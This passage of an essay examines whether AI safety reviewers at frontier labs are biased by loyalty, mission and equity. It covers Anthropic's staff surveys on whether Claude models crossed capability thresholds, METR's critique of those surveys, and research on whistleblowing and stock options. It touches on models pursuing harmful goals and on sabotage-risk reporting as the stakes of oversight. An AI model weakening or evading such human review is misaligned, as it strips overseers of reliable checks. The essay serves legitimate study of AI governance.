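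In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. They compared participants' public statements with their private judgements, and gave participants clear incentives to be objective.

An invented case shows why that comparison is useful. Two people read the same file on a company, one for a buyer who wants a low price and the other for a seller who wants a high one. The buyer's reader publicly values the company at $8 million and the seller's at $12 million. A researcher then offers each of them a bonus for a private estimate close to a neutral expert's. The private estimates should move towards the middle if the two had only been bargaining, but would stay far apart if each had come to believe their public figure, and both would then miss the bonus.

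In the real experiments, affiliation with an interested party influenced people's judgements even when they had good reason to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, and Moore and colleagues concluded that participants believed their biased assessments. So if a company paid its reviewers for accuracy, or asked for their honest opinion in private, a reviewer whose judgement had become more lenient would still give the same answer.

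Experiments like these are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it would be in a professional. Training and experience may reduce it. But a safety reviewer's affiliation lasts for years and can involve pay, friendship and belief in the company's purpose, so it may be much stronger than any affiliation a researcher can create in an experiment.

Loyalty can sway a judgment more easily when competent people disagree about the same evidence than when they are reading a simple measurement. AI safety researchers often disagree in this way. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement in *TASTE*, while building a test of whether AI models can judge research ideas. They asked ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed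 their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, about as often as chance would predict. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards when measured against researchers who had not taken part in the same conversation. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. From these confident judgements, Baig and colleagues picked 92 pairs in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels on those pairs 77% of the time.

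The 77% therefore comes from cases chosen because the answer seemed clear. A more conventional measure gave 83%, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 of the 92 pairs. Some of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and others because researchers differed about whether a technique would work.

Choosing between research proposals differs from deciding whether a model is dangerous, and a model reviewer has test results to go on. Still, these researchers often disagreed even though no product launch depended on their answers, so a reviewer who would prefer a mild conclusion can probably find a respectable argument for one.

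### Sixteen colleagues and a threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If it could, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own harmful goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had built automated tests for this, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that the company could no longer use them to rule out that the model had this ability. In one test, Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 427-fold using experimental tools. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold.

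Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether, after three months of work on better tools, the model would be more likely than not to replace an entry-level researcher in their field. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

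Anthropic had a good reason to go back to the five people who said the model had crossed the threshold. Some had given answers that were hard to reconcile with each other, for example that the model could replace a researcher but could not handle a week-long task even with human help. But the other 11 might also have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic did not report checking their answers. Questioning only the five could lower the number who thought the model had crossed, but could not raise it. Anthropic had also not decided in advance how many people giving that answer would be too many. It said only that it would expect "many" from a model that had really crossed.

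METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes more problems in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most reassuring answer available to staff was "unlikely", which the questionnaire defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would still have counted 0 of 16 as believing the model met the threshold. The questionnaire introduced the main question as one about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged people towards a low answer. One of the five never directly answered the question during the follow-up, so METR judged the claim that no participant believed the model met the threshold to be inaccurate.

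METR also said that employees might feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the conversations, and they gave it no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, had raised a similar worry in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure".

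The published record fits several explanations. The five may have been confused at first and right later. Talking to a colleague may have softened their judgement, or they may have kept their original view and stopped defending it. Separately, the evidence the reviewers assessed was the 16 staff's opinions of how the model handled their own kind of work. If ties to the company biased those opinions, even an impartial reviewer could have reached too mild a conclusion.

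Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct. METR agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR based its view largely on its own tests and on months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic also limited the harm a mistake could do by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

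The next decision depended even more on judgement. In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. In February, similar numbers had fallen after Anthropic talked to the respondents. It suspected that these would too, but did not follow up this time. It concluded that the model had not reached its new, higher threshold mainly because of a "qualitative judgment" by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed their work. Anthropic considered this judgement well informed but conceded that its basis was hard to show to outsiders.

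Critics have found the same reliance on impressions in biology. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, agrees with Anthropic's conclusions about a later model, Claude Opus 5, but calls the reasoning deeply flawed. Opus 5 matched or beat the more tightly controlled Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test, and Anthropic had no time for studies with human participants. According to Mahajan, Anthropic judged Opus 5 probably less dangerous partly because an early version had seemed worse at one long biological task.

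Anthropic had given a doubling of AI progress as an example of crossing its threshold. By November, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic nevertheless decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic usually gets such decisions right but objected strongly to this one. The decision depends heavily on what counts as progress, and Anthropic had argued in April that doubling each researcher's output would speed up progress by far less than a factor of two. Because METR's central estimate was just below two and its upper figure was three, an honest reviewer could have defended either answer.

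## Does a shared mission bias reviewers or strengthen them?

When test results could support either of two ratings, a reviewer's wider beliefs may determine which one they choose. Staff who took the job because they fear an AI catastrophe may be strict for that reason, but they may also become lenient if they come to see a setback for the company as a setback for safety.

### Releasing a model in the name of safety

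A shared mission can make reviewers lenient if they believe that powerful AI is coming whatever their company does, that their company is more careful than its rivals, and that slowing it down would therefore give less careful developers more influence over the technology. They can then favour releasing a doubtful model and feel that they are protecting the public.

Anthropic has made much the same argument in public. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities got far ahead of its safety research. It now argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according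 to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway is more convincing when applied to one company than to the whole industry. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would probably carry on. But if each company cites the others as its reason for continuing, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Some insiders don't think the pace is fixed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government for measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). A company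 can also pause briefly without losing its position. OpenAI halted some frontier training for two weeks in August and still released Astra at the start of September.

Staff at several companies may each believe that their own company is the careful one, and they can't all be right. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible developer. Yet according to GovAI, its new policy commits it to match a competitor's safeguards where those work better and cost about the same, so the company accepts that a rival may sometimes be ahead. A company can also be more careful than careless rivals and still release something dangerous.

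Even if both claims are true, a short delay may add very little risk. Suppose a reviewer thinks that losing the lead to a careless rival would raise the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, and that a ten-day delay has a 1 in 200 chance of losing it. The delay then adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk. Suppose also that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a similar catastrophe, and that ten more days of testing would halve it. The delay then removes 5 in 10,000, five times what it adds. But a reviewer who treats any delay as certain to lose the lead will count the full two percentage points, or 200 in 10,000, so the delay will seem to add 40 times as much risk as it removes. Nobody can measure these chances, so someone who already wants to release the model can easily choose figures that support doing so.

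The argument also has no obvious stopping point. Anthropic originally said it needed large models to study their dangers. After talking with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, some early investors believed it would not release models more capable than its rivals', though some employees later said this had never been an explicit commitment. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said pushed the frontier forward. Two years later it dropped the pledge to pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely regard this as a broken commitment. Each time, staff could reason that a company at the front can do more for safety than one that has fallen behind. They may have been right each time, but because the same argument supports every step, it gives a reviewer little help in recognising when the company has gone too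 far.

At best, the argument justifies releasing a risky model, but it can't show that the model is less risky. Dana, the reviewer whose testing software crashed in six of 50 runs, learns nothing about those runs from what a rival is doing. Her managers may decide that competition justifies a launch, but their decision shouldn't change her report. Anthropic's new policy may make honest reporting easier. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop, which gave a mission-minded reviewer a reason to soften the finding. The new policy lets the company respond more flexibly, which weakens that reason but also gives management more freedom to overrule the reviewer.

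### Doing wrong for an employer

Psychologists have studied employees who break ethical rules to help their employer, for instance by lying to placate a customer, selling an unsafe product or shredding documents. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) predicted in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* that people who identify strongly with their organisation would do this more, and tested the prediction in two field studies.

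BYU Marriott School's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love* reports that believing in a company's mission did not by itself make employees more likely to cut corners for it. This surprised the researchers, who had expected, for example, that a community activist who worked for a manufacturer proud of its social programmes might do so. The employees more likely to cut corners identified strongly with the company and also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that people should repay good treatment. So a safety reviewer who shares the company's goals may be less at risk than one who also feels indebted to it, perhaps because it gave them a rare chance to work on the problem they care about most.

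Umphress and Bingham (2011) proposed that decent people come to do this through what they called neutralisation, in which the employee overlooks the moral side of the act. A reviewer might leave a worrying test run out of a summary and think of it as keeping the summary short. This falls somewhere between silence and softened judgement, because the reviewer knows about the run but no longer sees leaving it out as hiding anything.

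Later research confirms that identification is linked to misconduct, but only weakly. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, 2023) pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people and found a correlation of 0.188, which means that differences in identification would account for about 3.5% of the differences in misconduct. The link was no stronger among people who had been with their employer longer.

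Mission may also matter less than self-interest. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) found that misconduct meant to help an employer had an average correlation of 0.09 with traits and attitudes that reflect a wish to help the employer, and 0.33 with those that reflect a wish to help oneself. Many people who break rules for their company may be acting mainly for their own benefit.

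This research mostly concerns acts that an observer would recognise as wrong, so it is more useful for understanding silence than sincere leniency.

### Mortgage managers who bought second homes

A study of the American housing bubble comes closer to measuring sincere belief. In the early 2000s, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors, which is called securitisation. House prices rose rapidly until 2006 and then crashed, which helped cause the financial crisis. Many people have since assumed that insiders saw the crash coming and kept selling anyway.

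Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by examining those insiders' own home purchases. Someone who expects house prices to collapse should at least avoid buying a second home. The researchers selected 400 midlevel managers from the 1,760 people registered for a large securitisation conference in early 2006 and traced their purchases through public records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law.

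The managers bought more housing as the bubble grew. In 2005, they made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with seven among the analysts and eight among the lawyers. The gap with the analysts remained after the researchers adjusted for age and for whether people already owned several homes, but the gap with the lawyers may have been due to chance. The managers also did not sell more homes than the other groups between 2004 and 2006.

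Cheng and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2010, all three groups had done worse financially than they would have by keeping the homes they had in 2000. The managers' shortfall was 2.7 percentage points larger than the analysts'. Managers who issued the securities, whom the public most suspected of knowing the truth, did about six points worse than managers who invested in them.

Large bonuses might explain some of the purchases, since the managers' average reported income rose by more than a third during the boom. But the analysts worked at similar firms, and their incomes also rose. Managers who expected their bonuses to vanish should have been more cautious about how much they spent relative to their income, but they were not noticeably so. Between 2007 and 2009 they sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had not planned to live in them for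 long.

The study can't rule out that some managers bet against housing in other ways, although that was difficult. It also measures their views on house prices in general, not on the risky loans they handled. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people in the business called some of their own products garbage. A manager could apparently know a particular product was bad and still believe the market as a whole was sound. Likewise, an AI reviewer could know one test was poor and still sincerely believe the company's overall approach was safe.

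None of this proves that the managers' judgement was biased. Cheng and colleagues accept that someone who weighed all the evidence rationally might also have missed the bubble. But such a mistake should have affected the analysts about as much as the managers, so it doesn't readily explain why the people who issued the securities did worst. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) suggested groupthink and cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs) as possible causes. They warned that changing how bankers are paid might not be enough to prevent another crisis.

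If AI reviewers share a mistaken belief about their company, asking whether they sincerely hold it won't reveal the mistake. The mortgage managers would have passed that test, since they had put their own savings into housing. But they seem to have believed there was no great danger, whereas many safety staff at AI companies say openly that the danger is enormous. Safety staff might instead be too ready to believe that their own employer should be the one to face it.

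### People who joined because they were afraid

A reviewer can be loyal to the goal of preventing a catastrophe without being loyal to the company that pays them. Approving a dangerous model would betray that reviewer's reason for taking the job. Bamber and Iyer found that auditors who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to accept a client's preferred position, and a mission might have a similar effect. But auditors' professional standards come from outside the client, while an AI company usually describes its own success as part of the mission. The mission therefore protects a reviewer's judgement only if the reviewer can imagine the company succeeding without achieving the mission.

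Research on dissent gives some support to the view that a shared mission strengthens reviewers. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies of when people challenge their own group's norms. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about its harm to individuals. A loyal employee may therefore be more likely than an indifferent one to object if they think the company is about to damage what it stands for.

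*Loyal rebels?* (2017) similarly found that, among working adults, organisational identification went with constructive rule-breaking only when people felt a high level of psychological discomfort. This suggests how the "better us than a rival" argument could do harm. A reviewer who dislikes a launch but believes that delay would help a worse rival may stop feeling that anything is wrong, and so lose the motive to object.

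Employees who identify with their organisation also speak up more in general, according to *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, which combined 40 studies. However, researchers usually count suggestions for improvement as speaking up, and proposing a better test is much easier than opposing a launch. Very strong identification may have the opposite effect. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of identification, describes earlier work on people whose needs become almost entirely tied to their organisation and who may suppress disagreement and support unethical behaviour.

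AI companies recruit partly through their missions. In its 2021 public announcement, Anthropic directed people who wanted to combine safety research with building larger models to its careers page. Such appeals show what a company wants applicants to care about, but not who accepted the jobs or what those people believe a few years later.

The July letter is the nearest thing to a survey of staff beliefs, but it is a poor substitute because its signers chose to take part and included AI workers of many kinds. Other evidence comes from individuals' impressions. Maxwell reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said people at Anthropic understood the stakes while many at OpenAI had not fully grasped them. If he is right, the mission may protect judgement much more at one company than at another.

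Hiring for mission also tends to select people who fear AI but accept that their company should be competing to build it. Someone who fears AI and thinks that building it faster is a mistake will probably not apply to a leading developer, and someone who reaches that view after joining may leave. A safety team could therefore consist entirely of worried people and still include few who doubt the case for competing, which is the argument most likely to make them lenient.

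### A warning from the head of alignment science

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. In September 2026, he publicly replied to Coxon's resignation. He wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap in which everyone seems to think the risk is real and nobody thinks they can stop alone.

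This is good evidence that fear of the employer does not silence everyone. Hubinger worked at Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, when he said that his own field had not solved its most important problem. He was not alone, as Fortune reported that two current employees had publicly agreed with Coxon.

Hubinger's example is weaker evidence about ordinary reviewers. A senior researcher with a public reputation may be able to say things that a newer colleague would not risk. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their views for the press while expressing fear in private. His account can't show how common this is, but it suggests that Hubinger's bluntness may have been unusual.

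Warning about the next decade also differs from objecting to next week's launch, because it doesn't involve accusing a colleague of misreading a test or asking the company to give up a particular release. Such warnings may even be good for business, since sceptics have long suspected that they are meant to make the products sound impressive. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt, and nothing suggests that Hubinger was insincere. But a company could welcome frank talk about extinction and still penalise staff who say that its new model has crossed a threshold. To find out whether a company does this, one would have to know what happened to people who raised such objections.

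Hubinger's statement is almost no evidence of whether a shared mission has softened his judgement. He also considers the risk from today's models low, which is consistent with the statement because he worries mainly about future systems that could improve themselves. He may well be right about both. But a shared mission could have biased his opinion of today's models without affecting his fear of future ones.

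Great fear of AI could even encourage leniency. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction has a strong reason to care which company builds superintelligence first. If they trust their own employer most, they may be more willing to overlook a doubtful result than a colleague who thinks the danger is exaggerated. So a reviewer's fear of AI is a poor guide to how strictly they will judge a test. A better check would be to give the same raw results to people who fear AI just as much but don't think Anthropic should win the race.

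### A critic who joined anyway

Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy since 2019, explained in November 2025 why he was leaving to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. His explanation is unusually useful because he accepted much of the case against AI companies and still decided to join one.

Carlsmith put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to try. In his view, the benefits of advanced AI did not justify the risk, so the only viable justification for building superintelligence was the "better us than a rival" argument that someone else might build it anyway.

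He nevertheless thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. A leading developer can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish the evidence, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He judged that these benefits outweighed Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He was also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when doing so would be commercially very costly. He thought some people could be right to work there even if Anthropic did more harm than good, provided their own work made things better.

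One objection is that working at the company would slowly change Carlsmith's mind. He took this seriously and planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, but he declined to promise that his opinions would never move towards his colleagues', because they might be right. This is reasonable, but if he became more optimistic after two years, neither he nor anyone else could easily tell whether he had learned something or merely adopted his colleagues' optimism. Outsiders can at least compare what he says later with his earlier writing, whereas most safety reviewers have no such record.

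Critics also worry that so many safety researchers now work at Anthropic that they will think alike and hesitate to criticise it. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real problem and that he was adding to it. Before joining, he arranged that he would need the company's approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish his other views on AI if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. That reduces the risk that he will stay silent, but he acknowledged that social pressure and confidential information could still limit what he said.

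The hardest objection concerns when a company should stop. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wished he were more confident that it would. Readers asked him what conditions would call for that, and one pointed to Holden Karnofsky's answer to a similar question. Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, said he would want out if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would decide based on what a pause could achieve, such as whether it would persuade governments and rivals to act or just make people laugh.

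That is a sensible way for an executive to think, but it leaves a reviewer without a fixed standard. When evidence of danger was uncertain, the reviewer would have to make a political forecast about whether a pause would achieve anything, and someone who believes that rivals will never stop can always predict that it wouldn't. One critic has suggested that Anthropic's staff write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. Before each round of tests, a reviewer could similarly record which results would justify a delay even if every competitor carried on. Anthropic had set no such standard before it surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6.

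## Does owning equity change what safety staff conclude or say?

Equity gives a reviewer a more personal reason to be lenient than a shared mission does. Suppose Dana, the reviewer whose testing software crashed, owns equity in her company. Delaying the launch may then make her poorer, whatever she believes about rivals or the future of AI.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that employees with more stock options are less likely to report misconduct, although there are other possible explanations. It's harder to tell whether equity also makes people's sincere judgements more lenient. No published study seems to have compared AI safety reviewers who own equity with those who don't.

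### What safety staff own

Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that staff held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. The fixed price averaged $2.91, so at the offering price each option was worth about $80 on average.

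Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put their combined equity at $232 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) put the average stake at more than $40 million. Early employees pull that average up. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. None of these figures separates safety staff from other employees.

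Anthropic staff can't yet sell most of their shares. Many will have to wait until spring 2027 to sell them or give them away, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). But on the first day of trading, directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, apart from the founders, could together sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). People hired in 2023 could sell up to $25 million each, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*.

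Many staff seem happy to keep their shares. When Anthropic let employees sell to private investors earlier in 2026, employees offered fewer shares than the investors wanted, according to TenderOffer.co (2026), citing Bloomberg. The employees may have expected the price to rise, just as the mortgage managers who bought second homes trusted the housing market. They may also have had tax or charitable reasons to wait.

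Anthropic also encourages staff to donate equity by adding shares of its own to their gifts. It reportedly promised to add three shares for each one that early recruits gave, on up to half of their equity. Its careers page later offered to add one share for each one given, on up to a quarter. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, drew attention to what this giving costs other shareholders.

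Less is known about equity at OpenAI, and the figures are older. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. It also reported that new hires would no longer have to wait six months for their equity to start vesting, or becoming theirs to keep. In October 2025, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation.

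Google DeepMind pays staff partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet. These trade publicly, so staff can usually sell them soon after they vest. Alphabet also earns a great deal from advertising and cloud computing, so a delay to one AI model should affect its share price less than it would at a company that mainly sells AI models. If the AI business made up a tenth of a parent company's value, a 5% fall in the value of the AI business would reduce the value of employees' shares by 0.5%.

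Equity can be the larger part of a researcher's pay. One participant in a 2024 online debate said mid-level pay at the leading companies was $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Judging by job listings at the time, all three companies gave equity to safety staff too.

An auditor could not accept equity as pay from a client, because American rules forbid anyone on the audit team, and their spouse and dependants, to own even one share in the company being audited. Regulators therefore don't have to judge whether a particular holding would sway a particular person. The audit firm still has a financial tie to the client, which pays its fee.

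Anthropic applies a similar ban to the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 for its public offering, describes the trustees who choose a majority of the board as "financially disinterested". Employees, however, will receive special shares that carry votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees, who have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, can together overrule the trustees.

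### What a delay would cost Dana

Suppose Dana holds $4 million of equity, about a tenth of the average at Anthropic. She is considering recommending a delay that would cut the company's value by 5%, which would cost her $200,000. But other people decide whether to delay. If her recommendation has a 10% chance of changing their decision, her expected cost is $20,000.

Now suppose the company is deciding whether to stop building the most advanced models, and that stopping would cut its value by 80%. Dana would lose $3.2 million if it stopped, or $320,000 in expectation if her advice again had a 10% chance of deciding the matter. Someone with the average Anthropic stake would lose ten times as much in each case. So equity probably matters least in the decisions reviewers make most often, and most in a rare decision about whether the company should go on at all.

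A 5% fall would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and $88.30 on their second, a fall of 9%. If Dana's stake had been worth $4 million at the first close, she would have lost about $365,000 by the second without delaying anything. Someone who has learned to ignore such swings may not worry much about the cost of a ten-day delay.

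Some recent recruits could be more exposed to a fall in the share price. When the price is $83, an option to buy at $2.91 behaves almost exactly like a share. An option to buy at $75 would be worth $8 if exercised immediately, and a 5% fall in the share price would cut that by about half, to $3.85.

Equity can give safety staff a reason for caution, because a serious accident could ruin the company. But shareholders lose at most what they own, however much harm the accident does to others. Suppose that launching a doubtful model on time has a 95% chance of raising the company's value by 5%, and a 5% chance of causing an accident that cuts its value by 80% and does $10 billion of damage to the public. On average, the public would lose $500 million. A reviewer with $4 million in equity would gain $30,000 on average, so she would favour the launch if she looked only at her own equity.

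If Dana pledged half of her equity to charity, she would personally lose half as much when the share price fell, but she would have a new reason to care about the price, because her gift would lose value too. How much the charity would lose depends on how generously the company matches her gift. Anthropic pays its match in shares, so the match also loses value when the price falls.

| | Delay (5% fall) | Leaving the race (80% fall) |
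|---|---|---|
| Dana's loss with no pledge | $200,000 | $3.2 million |
| Dana's loss with half pledged | $100,000 | $1.6 million |
| Charities' loss with no match | $100,000 | $1.6 million |
| Charities' loss if the company matches a quarter of her equity one for one | $150,000 | $2.4 million |
| Charities' loss if the company matches half of her equity three for one | $400,000 | $6.4 million |

With the most generous match, a delay would cost Dana and her charities a combined $500,000, compared with $200,000 had she pledged nothing. If she values money for her charities as much as money for herself, the pledge has made her conflict of interest worse. The conflict may also be harder to recognise, since few people feel corrupt for wanting to fund malaria nets or AI safety research.

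A safety researcher might have a conflict of interest without owning any equity. If she hopes that the founders' $112 billion will do great good, a 5% fall in the share price would mean $5.6 billion less for causes she may support. One Anthropic employee has said they would have almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed if they owned no equity, because their colleagues plan to give so much to similar causes. Pledging equity to charity still reduces the temptation of a house or an early retirement, but it removes little of the conflict for someone who cares mostly about charity.

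Pledges also leave the founders with a great deal to lose. If 80% of their holdings is worth $112 billion, the remaining 20% is worth $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. That is a thousand times Dana's stake, and the founders have far more say than she does. Management's equity could therefore lead it to overrule even a reviewer who owned none.

### Stock options and whistleblowers

The best-known evidence that equity keeps employees quiet comes from cases of accounting fraud. False accounts push up a company's share price, so employees with stock options gain while the fraud lasts and lose when someone exposes it.

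Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied stock options granted to ordinary employees, rather than top executives, at 663 companies whose shareholders had sued over misreporting. During the periods of misreporting, annual grants averaged 2.49% of these companies' shares, compared with 1.62% at a control group of companies. Among the companies accused of misreporting, grants averaged 2.44% of shares where no employee blew the whistle and 1.37% where one did. Grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped, according to Fortune (2017).

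Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by granting employees stock options, which give them a reason to stay quiet. Their results fit that explanation well, especially the fall in grants once the companies had nothing left to hide. But companies did not assign the options at random, and the study did not observe the motives of employees who said nothing.

Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Sloan offered two reasons why a company that misreports might grant more options without meaning to silence anyone. A company short of cash might exaggerate its profits and also pay staff in options because it can't afford higher salaries. Or managers might inflate the share price and then pay staff in options because overpriced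 shares are a cheap way to pay.

A later study, *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019), examined 9,508 company-years between 2004 and 2016, most of which had nothing to do with fraud. When ordinary employees' options increased, so did attempts to make profits look better. The link remained when the researchers tested for Sloan's alternative explanations, shortage of cash and overpriced shares. This counts against those explanations, at least for this related kind of behaviour, and supports the broader idea behind Call and colleagues' work, but the study didn't measure whistleblowing.

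Holderness and colleagues found the link between rank-and-file equity and earnings management in business activity, such as giving customers unusually easy credit or producing more stock than the company needed, but not in accounting estimates that people can bend by judgement alone. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, the researchers say ordinary employees have more opportunity to change business activity because they work close to it. Safety reviewers differ from these employees because their job is to make judgements. The researchers also couldn't tell whether employees had acted on their own or on executives' instructions.

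The link was weaker at companies with more independent boards, which suggests that close oversight can offset some of the effect of equity. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person's work affects the share price more and colleagues can watch one another. A small safety team advising on a major launch resembles those companies in that each reviewer's decision may matter a great deal.

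Experiments can show whether equity itself changes people's intentions, and they suggest that the form of the equity matters. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) found that managers with unrestricted stock, which they could sell immediately, were less willing to report fraud than managers with restricted stock, which they had to hold. One likely reason is that managers who can sell soon have more to lose from an immediate fall in the price, while those who must hold their shares for years have a stronger reason to stop the fraud before it grows.

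In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tried to separate the effects of vesting and price in an experiment with 211 managers. They told some managers that their options would vest soon and others that theirs would vest much later. They also varied whether the options were "in the money", meaning that the holder could buy shares for less than the market price.

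Among managers whose stock options would vest soon, those with valuable options were more willing to report the fraud than those with worthless ones. The reverse was true when vesting was far off. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people think more clearly when they either have something immediate to lose or have nothing at risk and plenty of time.

Half of the participants who held stock options also said they would sell their stock if they discovered the fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading. Some may have been willing to report the fraud because they planned to sell first. The study is a working paper under substantial revision, and it measured what people said they would do, so it is weak evidence about how real employees would act.

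Both experiments were about fraud, where a manager could expect the truth to come out eventually and hurt the share price. Long holding periods would do less to encourage a safety reviewer to speak up, because the reviewer could keep quiet about doubts over a model and still own valuable shares years later.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its reviewers may also learn things they can't legally trade on, such as that an important model is about to miss its launch date. While they know this, they can't sell their shares to end the conflict of interest unless they sell on a schedule set in advance, and most of their shares are still locked up.

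### Should companies pay reviewers in cash?

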